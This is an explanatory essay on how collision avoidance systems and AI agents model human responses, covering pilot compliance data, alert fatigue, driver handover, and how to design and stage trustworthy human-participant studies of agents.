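The user of a flattering chatbot usually has time to reconsider, but the crew of an airliner on a collision course may have less than a minute. Collision avoidance systems operate mostly in that short time. They only advise the pilots, so safety depends on how well the designers predicted what pilots would do in the few seconds after receiving the advice. Radar recordings show what pilots did in tens of thousands of cases.

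### How the system chooses an advisory

International rules require airliners to carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. TCAS first extends the paths of both aircraft in a straight line. If they would soon pass too close to each other, it compares a climb with a descent and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance. It then issues the gentlest instruction in that direction that achieves the required separation. In one example, the aircraft is climbing and the required separation is 400 feet. TCAS advises a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, because stopping the climb would leave too little room and a faster descent is unnecessary.

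These calculations assume the pilots start to respond after five seconds and then accelerate up or down at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. For any later change to the advisory, the standard model assumes they respond after 2.5 seconds and accelerate at 0.35 g.

A simple example shows how much the delay matters. Two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same height. Twenty seconds before they would meet, TCAS tells one crew to descend at 1,500 feet per minute. Accelerating at 0.25 g, their aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach that rate of descent.

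| Crew begins to respond after | Vertical distance when the aircraft pass |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 336 feet |
| 10 seconds | 211 feet |
| 15 seconds | 86 feet |

The last case is a *near mid-air collision*, which safety analysts define as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. They estimate that fewer than one in ten of these events is an actual collision.

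### Planning for a pilot who may be slow

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up a score for the expected outcome of each possible advisory in a large table that an optimisation program computed in advance. This makes the model of the pilot especially important, because the program optimises for whatever behaviour the model predicts, accurate or not. *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) raised the concern that such a model might not represent the real world well enough.

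*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) describes a research prototype that allows for variation in pilots' responses. In its model, a pilot has a one in six chance of responding to a first advisory at once, and the same chance in each later second. The average delay is still five seconds, but in the encounter above, 6.5% of these pilots would take 15 seconds or more to respond and have a near mid-air collision if the system did nothing further. A planner that assumes a delay of exactly five seconds predicts 336 feet of separation every time.

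The optimisation gives a near mid-air collision a cost of 1 and a first advisory a cost of 0.01. Reversing an advisory costs another 0.01, and strengthening it costs 0.009. The program then computes

J_k(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min over a′ of J_(k−1)(s′, a′)

Here s is the situation, including whether the pilot is following the current advisory, and k is the number of seconds left before the aircraft are close horizontally. C is the immediate cost of advisory a, and T is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The program starts at k = 0, where all that matters is whether the aircraft are too close vertically, and works backwards. In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.044 for advising a descent, 0.046 for no advisory and 0.055 for advising a climb, so the system advised a descent.

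The prototype also estimates during the flight whether the pilot is complying. It applies Bayes' rule to the aircraft's vertical speed, much as the type-learning agent in *Overcooked* updated its beliefs about its partner. If the aircraft keeps climbing after an advisory to descend, the estimated probability of compliance stays low and a different advisory may become the best choice.

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested several versions on half a million simulated encounters. One version was built for a pilot who always responds exactly on time, and another for a pilot whose delay varies. The table gives near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters.

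| Pilot in the simulation | System planned for an exact pilot | System planned for a variable pilot | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always responds on time | 5.8 | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Varies, and may keep following an old advisory after it changes | 9.3 | 6.5 | 20.6 |
| Varies, and may stop responding when the advisory changes | 14.0 | 7.2 | 26.9 |

The system that planned for an exact pilot had 142% more near mid-air collisions when the pilot behaved as in the last row. The system that planned for a variable pilot did well in all three rows, although its model of the pilot matched only the last one. It did almost as well as the other system when the pilot was punctual, but it issued advisories in 12.9% of encounters, compared with 11.5% for the other system.

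A better human model is therefore the main remedy for slow pilots, and it doesn't have to be exactly right. However, this result comes from simulated pilots. The comparison with TCAS also probably favours the prototype, because the simulations left out realistic sensor errors, which some of TCAS's rules exist to handle.

Earlier warnings also help, but have a greater drawback. If the crew in the encounter described above received the advisory 25 seconds ahead instead of 20, the share of near mid-air collisions would fall from 6.5% to 2.6%. But an earlier warning relies on a longer forecast, so the system would also warn many crews who were never in danger.

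### Pilots who don't comply

A pilot may also ignore the advisory. Londner and Moss (2018), in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, examined 80,955 encounters that US radars recorded between 2008 and 2016. All began with an advisory to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. Even by this lenient standard, pilots responded in only 56% of encounters.

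Compliance depended heavily on the situation. It was 29% when the advisory opposed the aircraft's current climb or descent, 45% when two aircraft were approaching parallel runways, and 7% when both were true. To comply, most of the pilots in that last group would have had to abandon a landing, often with the other aircraft in plain view. Ignoring an advisory is not always a mistake, since an earlier analysis that Londner and Moss cite found that TCAS issued 51% of its advisories when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude.

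In European recordings, the measured rate of pilot compliance depends heavily on the method. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, analysed 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They first compared each aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the required speed. By this strict method, pilots followed 38% of the advisories. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations (IFATCA), publicised an early version of the results, in which 34% of crews manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the one advised.

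Most of those pilots were probably slow rather than contrary. An aircraft might be climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when its crew receives an advisory to level off. If the crew waits five seconds and then responds at 0.25 g, as the standard model assumes, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute after eight seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore tried a second method, which allows for reaction time and the limits on acceleration. By this method, 55% of pilots followed the advisory, 31% responded too weakly, 9% did not respond, 4% responded too strongly and only 1% went the wrong way. A designer who relied on the 34% figure would be planning for behaviour that few pilots show.

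Pilots themselves report fewer lapses. The *TCAS RA Survey* estimated from their answers that they fail to follow about 11% of advisories. The gap may be partly because pilots who respond weakly believe they have complied. Their most common reason for not following an advisory, given in 45% of cases, was that they could see the other aircraft or had avoided it visually. The radar recordings don't show what the crew could see, so they can't be used to check how often this judgement was right.

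Using an average response rate can also make a system look safer than it is. Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million encounters in two ways. In one, every pilot had the same 66% chance of responding. In the other, the chance varied with the encounter but still averaged 66%. The estimated risk of a near mid-air collision was 21% higher with the varying rates when both aircraft had TCAS, and 11% higher when only one did.

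In an invented example, 90% of pilots respond in one set of 100 encounters, where responding would prevent one near mid-air collision. In another 100 encounters, responding would prevent 50, but only 42% of pilots respond. Applying the average response rate of 66% to both groups predicts 0.66 × 51, or about 34 prevented events. The true number is 0.9 × 1 + 0.42 × 50, or about 22. The prediction is too high because pilots respond less often in the group where responding would prevent more near mid-air collisions.

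Londner and Moss acknowledge that pilots in real danger might respond more often than they assumed. Their estimate for dangerous encounters uses response rates from everyday ones, in which pilots could often see the other aircraft and safely ignore the advisory.

A better model of how pilots react could still change which advisory is best. Away from parallel approaches, pilots followed 58% of advisories to climb and 69% of those to descend. Suppose that in some encounter a climb would prevent a collision 95% of the time if the pilot followed the advisory, and a descent 90% of the time. A system that assumes full compliance would choose the climb. At the recorded rates, however, the climb would succeed in about 55% of cases and the descent in about 62%. Giving a stronger instruction as a precaution would not help, because a pilot who ignores a moderate climb will probably ignore a steep one.

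### Conflicting instructions over Überlingen

When both aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, the two computers coordinate. The computer on the aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses its advisory first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb", which limits the second computer to compatible advisories. Either crew can still disobey its advisory. If one crew obeys and the other does the opposite of what it was told, both aircraft climb or both descend, and the second crew would have been safer staying level.

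In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed instructions from air traffic control that conflicted with the advisory from their collision avoidance system, TCAS. According to Katz and colleagues, one factor was that TCAS plans for a single future and can produce bad outcomes when people behave very differently from its assumptions. Such cases are rare, but EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2022) also reports events in which pilots manoeuvred opposite to the advisory, which reduced the system's safety benefit.

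A more accurate reaction time would not have solved this problem, because the crew was following the controller's instruction, so the remedy has to include the controller. Under current procedures, pilots must give the advisory priority over air traffic control, and controllers must stop giving instructions to separate an aircraft once they know that its crew is responding to an advisory. Until they know, they may still give instructions that conflict with it.

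TCAS can also reverse an advisory if the aircraft is moving against it and certain other conditions hold, which helps prevent two aircraft from chasing each other up or down. But a reversal requires pilots to change course quickly, and in the European recordings more than half of the pilots didn't react correctly when an advisory reversed or became stronger.

### Testing for slow, absent and opposite responses

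Developers can't stage thousands of near collisions with real crews, so most tests use simulation. They generate encounters from a statistical model of how aircraft move near one another, which researchers fitted to nine months of radar data. They then compare the system with no system at all:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

A risk ratio of 0.125 means that the system reduces the risk of collision by a factor of eight. Katz and colleagues report roughly this reduction for TCAS when one aircraft carries it, and a 62-fold reduction when both do and the pilots follow their advisories. A risk ratio means little unless the developer also states how the simulated pilots behave.

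To test slow responses, developers can vary the delay at random. To test missing responses, they can give each simulated pilot a probability of ignoring the advisory, ideally one that depends on the encounter. Opposite responses are harder to cover. One of the two pilot models from 2011 includes a pilot who keeps descending after the advisory has changed to a climb. Neither includes a pilot who deliberately flies against the first advisory, as the crew over Überlingen did, so a good score against both models would not show how a system handles that case.

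Random simulation also wastes most of its runs on harmless encounters. If the probability of a near mid-air collision is one in a billion, a reliable estimate requires billions of runs. Developers can instead generate dangerous encounters more often and correct the estimate afterwards. If they make one kind of encounter 1,000 times as common as in reality, they count each failure in it as a thousandth of a failure.

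Another technique, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways the system can fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), which applied it to ACAS X, notes that designers can't remove the risk completely, partly because pilots take time to respond and the system must not warn too often. The search can find unexpected combinations, such as a late response followed by a turn, but only among behaviours the simulator allows.

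Flights with people therefore remain necessary, even though they cover far fewer situations. The ACAS X team flew 279 scripted encounters in controlled airspace, keeping the aircraft safely apart. The team then changed the system in response to pilots' comments on the warnings and several performance problems. Ordinary airline pilots next flew with the system for nine months in real operations, which revealed further problems with its traffic alerts and tracking. These flights could show whether the system warned at sensible times, but real collision threats are too rare for them to show how crews would respond.

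Monitoring continues after release. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues an advisory, it also transmits a record that ground stations can receive. The American and European studies of pilot response both used these records, so designers can replace an assumed response rate with a measured one.

### Warnings that people learn to ignore

All the pilot models described so far treat each encounter as new, but real pilots remember earlier warnings. As traffic became denser, TCAS issued more *nuisance alerts*, warnings about aircraft that posed no danger. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) reports that repeated false or nuisance alerts have reduced pilots' trust and led crews to switch TCAS to standby or to a mode that shows nearby traffic but gives no instructions.

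It is unclear how common this is. Michalski and Drozdowski found the mode without instructions in use on 0.6% of 122,068 airline flights, but they believe most of those crews had selected it by mistake. They also excluded flights below about 10,000 feet and periods shorter than five minutes. Their figures therefore leave out approaches to parallel runways, where pilots typically switch off the instructions and distrust is most likely to show.

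A cautious warning system can prevent fewer collisions than a selective one, because pilots who receive many needless warnings may start to ignore them. Suppose a cautious system detects all ten dangerous encounters in a year but also gives 200 needless warnings, and its pilots come to follow only 60% of its advisories. It prevents six collisions. A more selective system detects nine of the ten and gives 50 needless warnings, and its pilots follow 90% of its advisories. It prevents about eight. A simulation that assumed the same response rate for both systems would favour the cautious one, whatever that rate was.

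The 2011 prototype's small penalty for each advisory discourages needless warnings, but it doesn't represent pilots' loss of trust. A better human model would let the response rate depend on the warnings a pilot has received before. Researchers would need to follow the same pilots over months or years to estimate this effect, since separate encounters can't show how one pilot changes.

### Drivers who must take over, and traffic that can't react

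A self-driving car that sometimes hands control back depends on a person in much the same way. A driver who is reading must look up, work out what is happening, take the wheel and choose what to do. If the car allows only as much time as the typical driver needs, it will hand over too late for the slower half of drivers. Practice in a quiet simulator may also make drivers seem faster than they would be after an hour in which nothing happened.

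The car can alert the driver earlier, or slow down and stop if the driver doesn't respond. But stopping in a fast lane creates a hazard for the traffic behind, and alerting the driver every few minutes may teach them to take the wheel without really checking the road. Better prediction could help where the car can detect that this particular driver is looking away. Still, predicting that a driver is distracted doesn't make them ready to take over, so a car that can't wait for the driver needs a safe action it can take on its own.

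The people outside the car are just as important. Developers can test driving software by replaying recorded traffic around a simulated car, but the recorded drivers can't respond to anything the simulated car does differently. Imagine a recording in which one car follows another at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind. The software takes the place of the front car and brakes at 5 metres per second squared because it detects a pedestrian. The recorded car behind drives on at the same speed and hits it after

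√(2 × 20 / 5) = 2.8 seconds

When driving software is tested against a replay of recorded traffic, the recorded drivers can't react to it, so the test may count a crash that a real driver would probably have prevented by braking. Replay can also make unsafe software look safe, which is more dangerous. If a recorded driver slowed down to let someone in, that driver will slow down again in every replay, even if the software now pushes in much more aggressively.

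Reactive traffic models remove this fault by letting the simulated drivers respond to the car, but designers must again assume they know how people react. If every simulated driver brakes for a car that cuts in, the software can learn that cutting in is safe, just as an agent in a cooperative game can learn to rely on a move that its partner won't make. A useful test would vary how long drivers take to brake and include some who don't brake at all. Running the same software with both replayed and reactive traffic would also help, because a crash in only one of them points to an assumption that someone should check.

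Accident records from real use avoid both kinds of simulation error, but they rarely isolate the effect of the machine. Between 1970 and 2025, the rate of mid-air collisions between jet airliners fell by a factor of nearly 100. The collision avoidance system TCAS probably contributed, but air traffic control, training and procedures also improved over that period. General aviation in the United States, mostly small private aircraft, has about 160 times the airliners' current collision rate. These aircraft are less likely to have collision avoidance equipment, but their pilots also rely more on looking out of the window and fly in dense traffic near airports.

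Comparing robotaxis with human drivers raises the same difficulty. The human drivers would need to cover the same kinds of road at the same times and in the same weather. Minor crashes also distort the comparison if a company records every scrape while ordinary drivers report only some of theirs. And a robotaxi can misjudge a particular situation, such as how cyclists pass a stopped car, yet still have a low crash rate if that situation is rare where the company operates.

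### Following a machine that is wrong

People may also follow a machine's bad advice. In a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues, participants followed a robot during a staged evacuation, although some had earlier seen it make mistakes. This suggests that seeing a machine fail doesn't necessarily stop people from relying on it in an emergency. The experiment is weaker evidence about real fires, because participants may have assumed that the researchers wouldn't let a robot lead them into danger.

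If people don't check the robot's directions against what they know of the building, a safeguard the designer may have expected is missing, and the group will follow the robot when it is wrong. A better model of human behaviour would reveal this problem but would not correct the directions. The robot needs to recognise when it may be lost and stop guiding.

TCAS already has a rule of this kind, withholding its instruction when it is highly uncertain about the other aircraft's path. The pilots can still look for the other aircraft and listen to air traffic control. But a visitor in a smoke-filled corridor may have no other guide, so a robot that stops too readily could leave people waiting when even an imperfect route would have got them out. How cautious the robot should be depends on how often its directions are wrong and on what people would do without it. Stopping does little harm if they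 would probably leave by the door they came in through, but people could die if that door is blocked and they know no other.

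## How is a study with people designed so that its result can be trusted?

To decide when a robot should stop guiding people out of a building, its designers need to know what those people would do without it. They could run drills with and without the robot, but the results would mislead them if the visitors who knew the building best all followed the robot, or if everyone practised the route with it before trying alone. Researchers have to prevent such problems before the study starts, because they can rarely correct them in the analysis.

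### From the claim to the main outcome

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) is a detailed plan for a study the researchers had not yet run. In their game, a person and an agent land a spacecraft together. The agent controls the main engine and the person controls the side thrusters, so neither can land it alone. The researchers trained their agents with simulated partners that have human-like reaction delays and limited perception. They expect these agents to score higher with people than agents trained by any of three other methods.

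A study that compares training methods needs several agents trained by each method. A company checking whether its finished agent is ready for customers needs to test only that agent, but with many kinds of customer.

The choice of comparison also depends on the claim. Each of 100 participants will play 20 short games alone, 20 with each of the four types of agent, and then 20 alone again. The difference between the two solo rounds will show how much people improve over the session.

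Researchers then have to decide whether to randomly assign people, tasks, clinics or weeks. METR assigned tasks in its trial with programmers, while the independent trial in Nairobi assigned clinicians. Smaller units are more numerous, which makes an estimate more precise, but the effect on one can carry over to the next. If clinicians had the AI tool for every other patient, they would learn things from its warnings that also helped them treat the patients in between, and the measured benefit would shrink. Assigning clinicians instead of patients reduces this carryover, but the similarity of the two groups in Nairobi then depends on 103 clinicians, however many thousands of patients they see.

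The main outcome should be fixed before anyone sees the data. Suppose an agent makes no difference and the researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

To *preregister* a study, researchers deposit a dated plan that names the outcome, the sample and the analysis, so that readers can see what they changed later. Bean and colleagues preregistered their trial of medical advice but afterwards added tests of the models alone, including those with simulated patients. The added tests are still informative, but the researchers had more freedom in choosing them.

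Simmons and colleagues plan three comparisons, one with each rival method, and will count their claim as supported only if all three are statistically significant. They do not correct for multiple tests, because requiring every test to succeed already makes a false claim less likely. This requirement also makes a true claim harder to confirm. If each test had an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and the tests were independent, all three would succeed only 51% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because the tests use the same participants and the same agents of the new type.

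### The same people or different people?

In a *between-participant* design, each person meets only one agent, while in a *within-participant* design, each person meets all of them. The within-participant design removes much of the noise from differences in skill. If one person scores 200 with agent A and 220 with agent B, and another scores 20 and 40, both score 20 points higher with B, although their scores are far apart.

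But people learn as they play. If they improve by 10 points from one round to the next and everyone meets A first, B will appear 10 points better than it is. Researchers can have half the participants start with each agent, so that practice helps both equally. With four agents there are 24 possible orders, but four well-chosen orders are enough to put each agent in each position once. Simmons and colleagues instead pick each person's order at random and adjust for any slight imbalance in the analysis.

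Neither method removes the effect that one particular agent has on how people play with the next. Someone who has just played with a stubborn partner may have learned to keep out of its way, and may then leave a more flexible partner to do all the work. Researchers can check for this by comparing results from only the first agent each person met, which no earlier agent could have affected. With 100 people and four agents, that leaves about 25 people per agent, so the check can reveal only large problems.

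When people can't unlearn what one condition teaches them, it is safer to use a between-participant design, in which each person is assigned to only one condition. For example, someone who learns from a chatbot that a sudden, severe headache may be an emergency will still know this when they face the same scenario without the chatbot. Bean and colleagues gave each person two scenarios but kept them in the same group for both.

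Many studies compare some conditions within each person and others between people. In the kitchen study by Zhang and colleagues, each participant played with all six agents but in only one of two kitchens. Nobody had to learn two layouts, and each person's results with the six agents could still be compared.

### How many people?

The answer depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Researchers often express it as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. By convention, d = 0.5 is a medium difference. They usually aim for 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For two separate groups, the number of people needed in each is about

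n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If each person meets both agents and their two scores have a correlation of r, the total number of people is about

n = 2 × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

| Difference to detect | Separate groups | Same people, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5 | 63 per group, 126 in total | 26 in total |
| d = 0.2 | 393 per group, 786 in total | 157 in total |

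A standard t-test needs one or two more people than these formulas give, and any study should recruit extra to allow for dropout.

A study can need far fewer people if each person tries both agents. In the pilot study for the spacecraft game, 20 people played alone, and their average scores had a standard deviation of 211 points because some landed consistently and others hardly ever did. If scores with an agent varied as much, a study with separate groups would need almost 780 people per group to detect a difference of 30 points. If each person played with both agents and the correlation between their scores was 0.9, 78 people in total would be enough. The 0.9 is an assumption, and researchers should check the correlation in a pilot study before relying on it.

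For success rates, the number in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the study of simulated customers by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. A study needs about 158 independent conversations per group to detect a difference of this size. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many, so a study large enough to show that a simulator is badly wrong may be far too small to show that it is accurate.

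Researchers should base the difference a study is designed to detect on what would change their decision, not on the result of a small pilot. Pilot estimates vary a great deal, and those promising enough to justify a larger study tend to be too high.

### Why 400 games are not 400 people

The 158 conversations must be independent, and conversations with the same person are not. Someone who writes unclear messages in one task will probably do so in the next. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between people. If each person supplies m scores, the study needs more scores by a factor of

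1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With four conversations per person and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so the researchers need about 300 conversations per group, from about 75 people. If 20 people play 20 games each and ρ is 0.5, their 400 games estimate the average score only as precisely as about 38 independent games would.

Published studies differ in how they handle repeated measurements from the same participant. Bean and colleagues report tests on 600 responses per group, though most participants gave two. The statistical tests of Strouse and colleagues allow for differences in skill between participants, but the error bars in their graphs treat every game as independent, so they are probably too narrow. Their tests also appear to assume that everyone gains equally from a better partner. Their agent's advantage in soups delivered (t = 7.8 or more against each main rival) is large enough that it would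 probably survive a stricter analysis, but the narrow preference for it over the clone-trained agent (p = 0.047) might not.

Training adds another source of chance. Agents trained by the same method can behave differently depending on their random starting points, or *training seeds*. If a study tests only one agent from each method, a lucky training run can make a method look better than it is, and recruiting more people won't reveal the mistake.

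A *mixed model* deals with both problems by estimating how much people and training runs vary. Simmons and colleagues will train ten agents by each method. They will give each participant a number from 1 to 10, which decides which of the ten agents that person meets from every method, so that ten people play with each agent. Their model is

score(i, j) = β₀ + βⱼ + uᵢ + v(j, k) + ε(i, j)

Here score(i, j) is participant i's average over 20 games with an agent of type j.

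- β₀ is the typical score with the new type of agent.
- βⱼ is how much higher or lower the typical score is with type j. The study's main question is whether this is below zero for all three rivals.
- uᵢ is participant i's general skill.
- v(j, k) is how far the agent from training run k differs from the average agent of its type.
- ε(i, j) is everything else, including how well this person happens to suit this agent.

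Averaging the 20 games first means that the model doesn't mistake them for 20 independent results.

When two types of agent are compared within the same people, skill cancels out. With K training runs per method and N participants, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × (σᵥ² / K + σₑ² / N))

where σᵥ is the standard deviation between training runs and σₑ that of the remaining variation. Suppose that σᵥ is 10 points and σₑ is 40.

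| Training runs per method | Participants | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15.2 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 14.2 points |
| 10 | 100 | 7.2 points |

A hundred people who play with ten agents from each method give a much better estimate than 10,000 people who all play with the same one. Ten runs are still too few to measure σᵥ itself precisely, and Simmons and colleagues say they will make no claim about its size if the data can't support one. They also state in advance what they will do if people's skill falls into two clusters, as it did in the pilot.

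Zhang and colleagues drew each participant's partners at random from eight training runs per method, which protects well against a lucky run. But they compared the scores with a test designed for separate groups of people, although the same people had met every agent. Ignoring this pairing usually makes a test more likely to miss a real difference. The test also ignored the training runs, which makes it more likely to find a difference that does not exist. It is hard to tell which error was larger.

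### Who takes part, and who is left at the end

Strouse and colleagues accepted only people in the United States who had completed at least 20 studies on Prolific, with an approval rate of at least 95%. Such rules keep out careless participants, but they also select people who are practised at following on-screen instructions and who may cope with a confusing agent better than a new customer would. Bean and colleagues matched each group to the UK population on demographic characteristics, which helps, but two people of the same age and sex can differ greatly in patience or experience with chatbots. If such traits might change the result, researchers should measure them and analyse people with different traits separately. Simmons and colleagues plan to do this for age and video game experience.

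When participants act out a task, the study is limited in what it can show, even if the sample is representative. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and after small pilots they rewrote the scenarios to address the participant as "you". This may make a scenario easier to imagine, but it can't make participants feel the fear that a real symptom would cause. For harmless tasks, researchers can let people bring their own task, such as a trip they actually want to plan.

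Participants can also behave differently because they know which group they are in. People who hoped to use AI may make less effort without it, and people who have it may try to show that it works. Researchers can't hide whether someone has an assistant, but they can hide which of two assistants the person has. In the spacecraft study, participants will know the agents only by colour. Anyone who has to judge the outcomes should not know which participants had the assistant.

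Dropout can make randomly assigned groups no longer comparable. Suppose 100 people are assigned to an agent and 100 to a control group. Ten leave the agent group in frustration, and 54 of the remaining 90 succeed, or 60%. Everyone in the control group stays, and 55 succeed. The agent seems to help, but if the ten who left would have failed, its success rate across all 100 people is 54%, slightly below the control group's 55%. Researchers should report how many people left each group and check whether the result still holds under pessimistic assumptions about those who left.

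In the medical study, 493 people started but didn't finish. Most of them, 392, left before interacting with a model or starting the control task. The other 101 came fairly evenly from the four groups, with 20 to 30 leaving each. This is reassuring, although similar numbers don't prove that the same kinds of people left each group.

Removing people afterwards carries the same risk. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* recruited 119 people, then excluded games with inactive players and questionnaires with wrong answers to trap questions. Its published statistics imply that about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings. Some exclusions are sensible, but a person may stop playing because the agent is frustrating. Researchers should preregister their exclusion rules and report the result with and without the excluded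 people.

### Is the participant a person?

Researchers who recruit people online instead of simulating users may still get answers from language models. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answers surveys by itself. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, the agent passed nearly all of the filters that online surveys commonly use. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human.

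The experiment shows what such an agent can do, but it doesn't measure how many participants use one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the threat and confuse different risks. An automated account that takes thousands of surveys is a different problem from a person who asks a chatbot to polish one answer. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the dispute, though that doesn't make the distinction wrong.

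The second habit may be common. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them may have had innocent reasons, such as translating the question. Other participants could have typed out an answer from a chatbot on their phone, which this measure would miss. The 45% is therefore a reason for concern, but it doesn't estimate how many people used AI.

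In studies of simulated users, this contamination hides part of the difference between people and simulators that the researchers are trying to measure. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 63.6% with people and 77.8% with simulators, but 30% of the supposed people let a language model write their messages, and the agent does as well with them as with the simulators. The measured rate for people would be 67.9%, and the gap would shrink from 14.2 points to 9.9, making the simulators look more realistic than they are.

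Attention checks are a weak defence against AI-written answers. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed them to catch careless or confused people, and language models are good at following complicated instructions. Identity checks confirm who owns an account, but not who writes the answers. Recording pastes and typing speed can catch a lazy user, but an agent can imitate human typing. Westwood suggests that researchers rely less on unverified online samples and more on alternatives such as face-to-face interviews and student samples. Researchers testing a conversational agent could invite some participants to a laboratory and check whether they behave like the online group.

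Any automatic filter also needs testing on known people and known AI agents, because it will miss some agents and wrongly flag some people. For example, a filter might catch 90% of agents and wrongly flag 5% of people. If 100 of 1,000 participants were agents, it would flag 90 agents and 45 people, so a third of those it removed would be human. If many of those 45 people write formally or use translation software, removing them will make the sample less like the public.

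### Consent, pay and when to stop

Before they consent, participants should know that they will deal with an AI system, what the researchers will record, and that they can leave without a penalty. Sometimes full disclosure would spoil the study, as when researchers want to see whether people notice bad advice. An ethics committee then has to judge whether the concealment is justified, and the researchers should explain it in a *debriefing* at the end.

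Debriefing also protects participants from bad advice the agent gave them. In the medical study, a participant described the symptoms of a brain bleed, and one of the models told them to lie down in a dark room. Someone who remembers that advice could follow it years later when they have a real headache, so a study of this kind should end by giving every participant the correct answer.

Pay affects both fairness and data quality. Strouse and colleagues paid $4.00 plus 10 cents for each soup, an average of $10.74 for about half an hour. The bonus gave people a reason to play well. But in a between-participant study, the same bonus would pay people less if they were assigned a worse agent. Researchers can correct this by topping up the lower-earning group's pay afterwards. Participants should also not lose money when the equipment fails. When a technical fault in the medical study stopped the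 models from replying to 98 people, Bean and colleagues paid them all and recruited replacements.

The researchers also changed their stopping rule because of the fault. They had planned on exactly 300 people per group with two responses each, but instead collected 600 responses per group with at most two per person. Such a change does little harm if researchers make it because of a fault, not because of the results, and if they report it.

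Stopping a study as soon as the results look good makes it more likely to find a difference that doesn't exist. If two agents are equally good and a researcher tests the difference at five evenly spaced points, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of this error rises from 5% to about 14%. Researchers who want to look early can plan to require a p-value below about 0.016 at each of the five points, which brings the overall chance back to 5%.

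Studies that could hurt someone need a different rule for stopping early. An independent monitor can review the results without showing them to the researchers, and can stop the study if one group is being harmed. Stopping for harm can require weaker evidence than declaring the agent a success, because waiting for certainty would expose more people to the danger.

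## In what order should simulators, recruited people and real use come?

Like a single study, the whole series of tests between an agent's first version and its ordinary use needs a rule for stopping early. A sensible series starts where mistakes do little damage and hurt nobody, and exposes more people to the agent only if the results of each test justify it. Testing of the ACAS X collision avoidance system followed roughly this order: simulated encounters, scripted flights, months of airline service, and then monitoring.

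### Five stages and their stopping rules

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle returns. Before any testing, it decides that the agent must complete at least 60% of requests, with staff taking the rest, and that serious errors, such as refunding the wrong person, must occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. (These figures, like the others in this example, are invented.)

The shop first tests the agent on thousands of tasks with several simulated customers, some of whom give wrong order numbers, change their minds or attempt fraud. Most general-purpose simulators are easier to serve than people, so an agent that can't complete 60% of tasks with them will probably not do so with people, and should go back to its developers. An agent that refunds the wrong person even once should also go back, once someone has read the conversation and checked that the simulated customer wasn't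 at fault. A good result only justifies moving the agent to the next stage of testing.

Recruited people then attempt a random sample of the tasks, which checks the simulator as well as the agent. Zhou and colleagues propose their index of similarity between simulated and real users as an audit before deployment, but the index doesn't reliably predict the agent's success rate with people, so the shop still needs to measure that rate. The shop should go no further if the rate could plausibly be below 60%, or if people run into a serious error that simulation missed. If simulation missed a serious error, the simulator needs repair as well as the agent, because it may be missing other errors of the same kind.

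This stage can't show whether serious errors are rare enough. Even if 150 conversations pass without one, the true rate could still be 2%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 conversations without a serious error.

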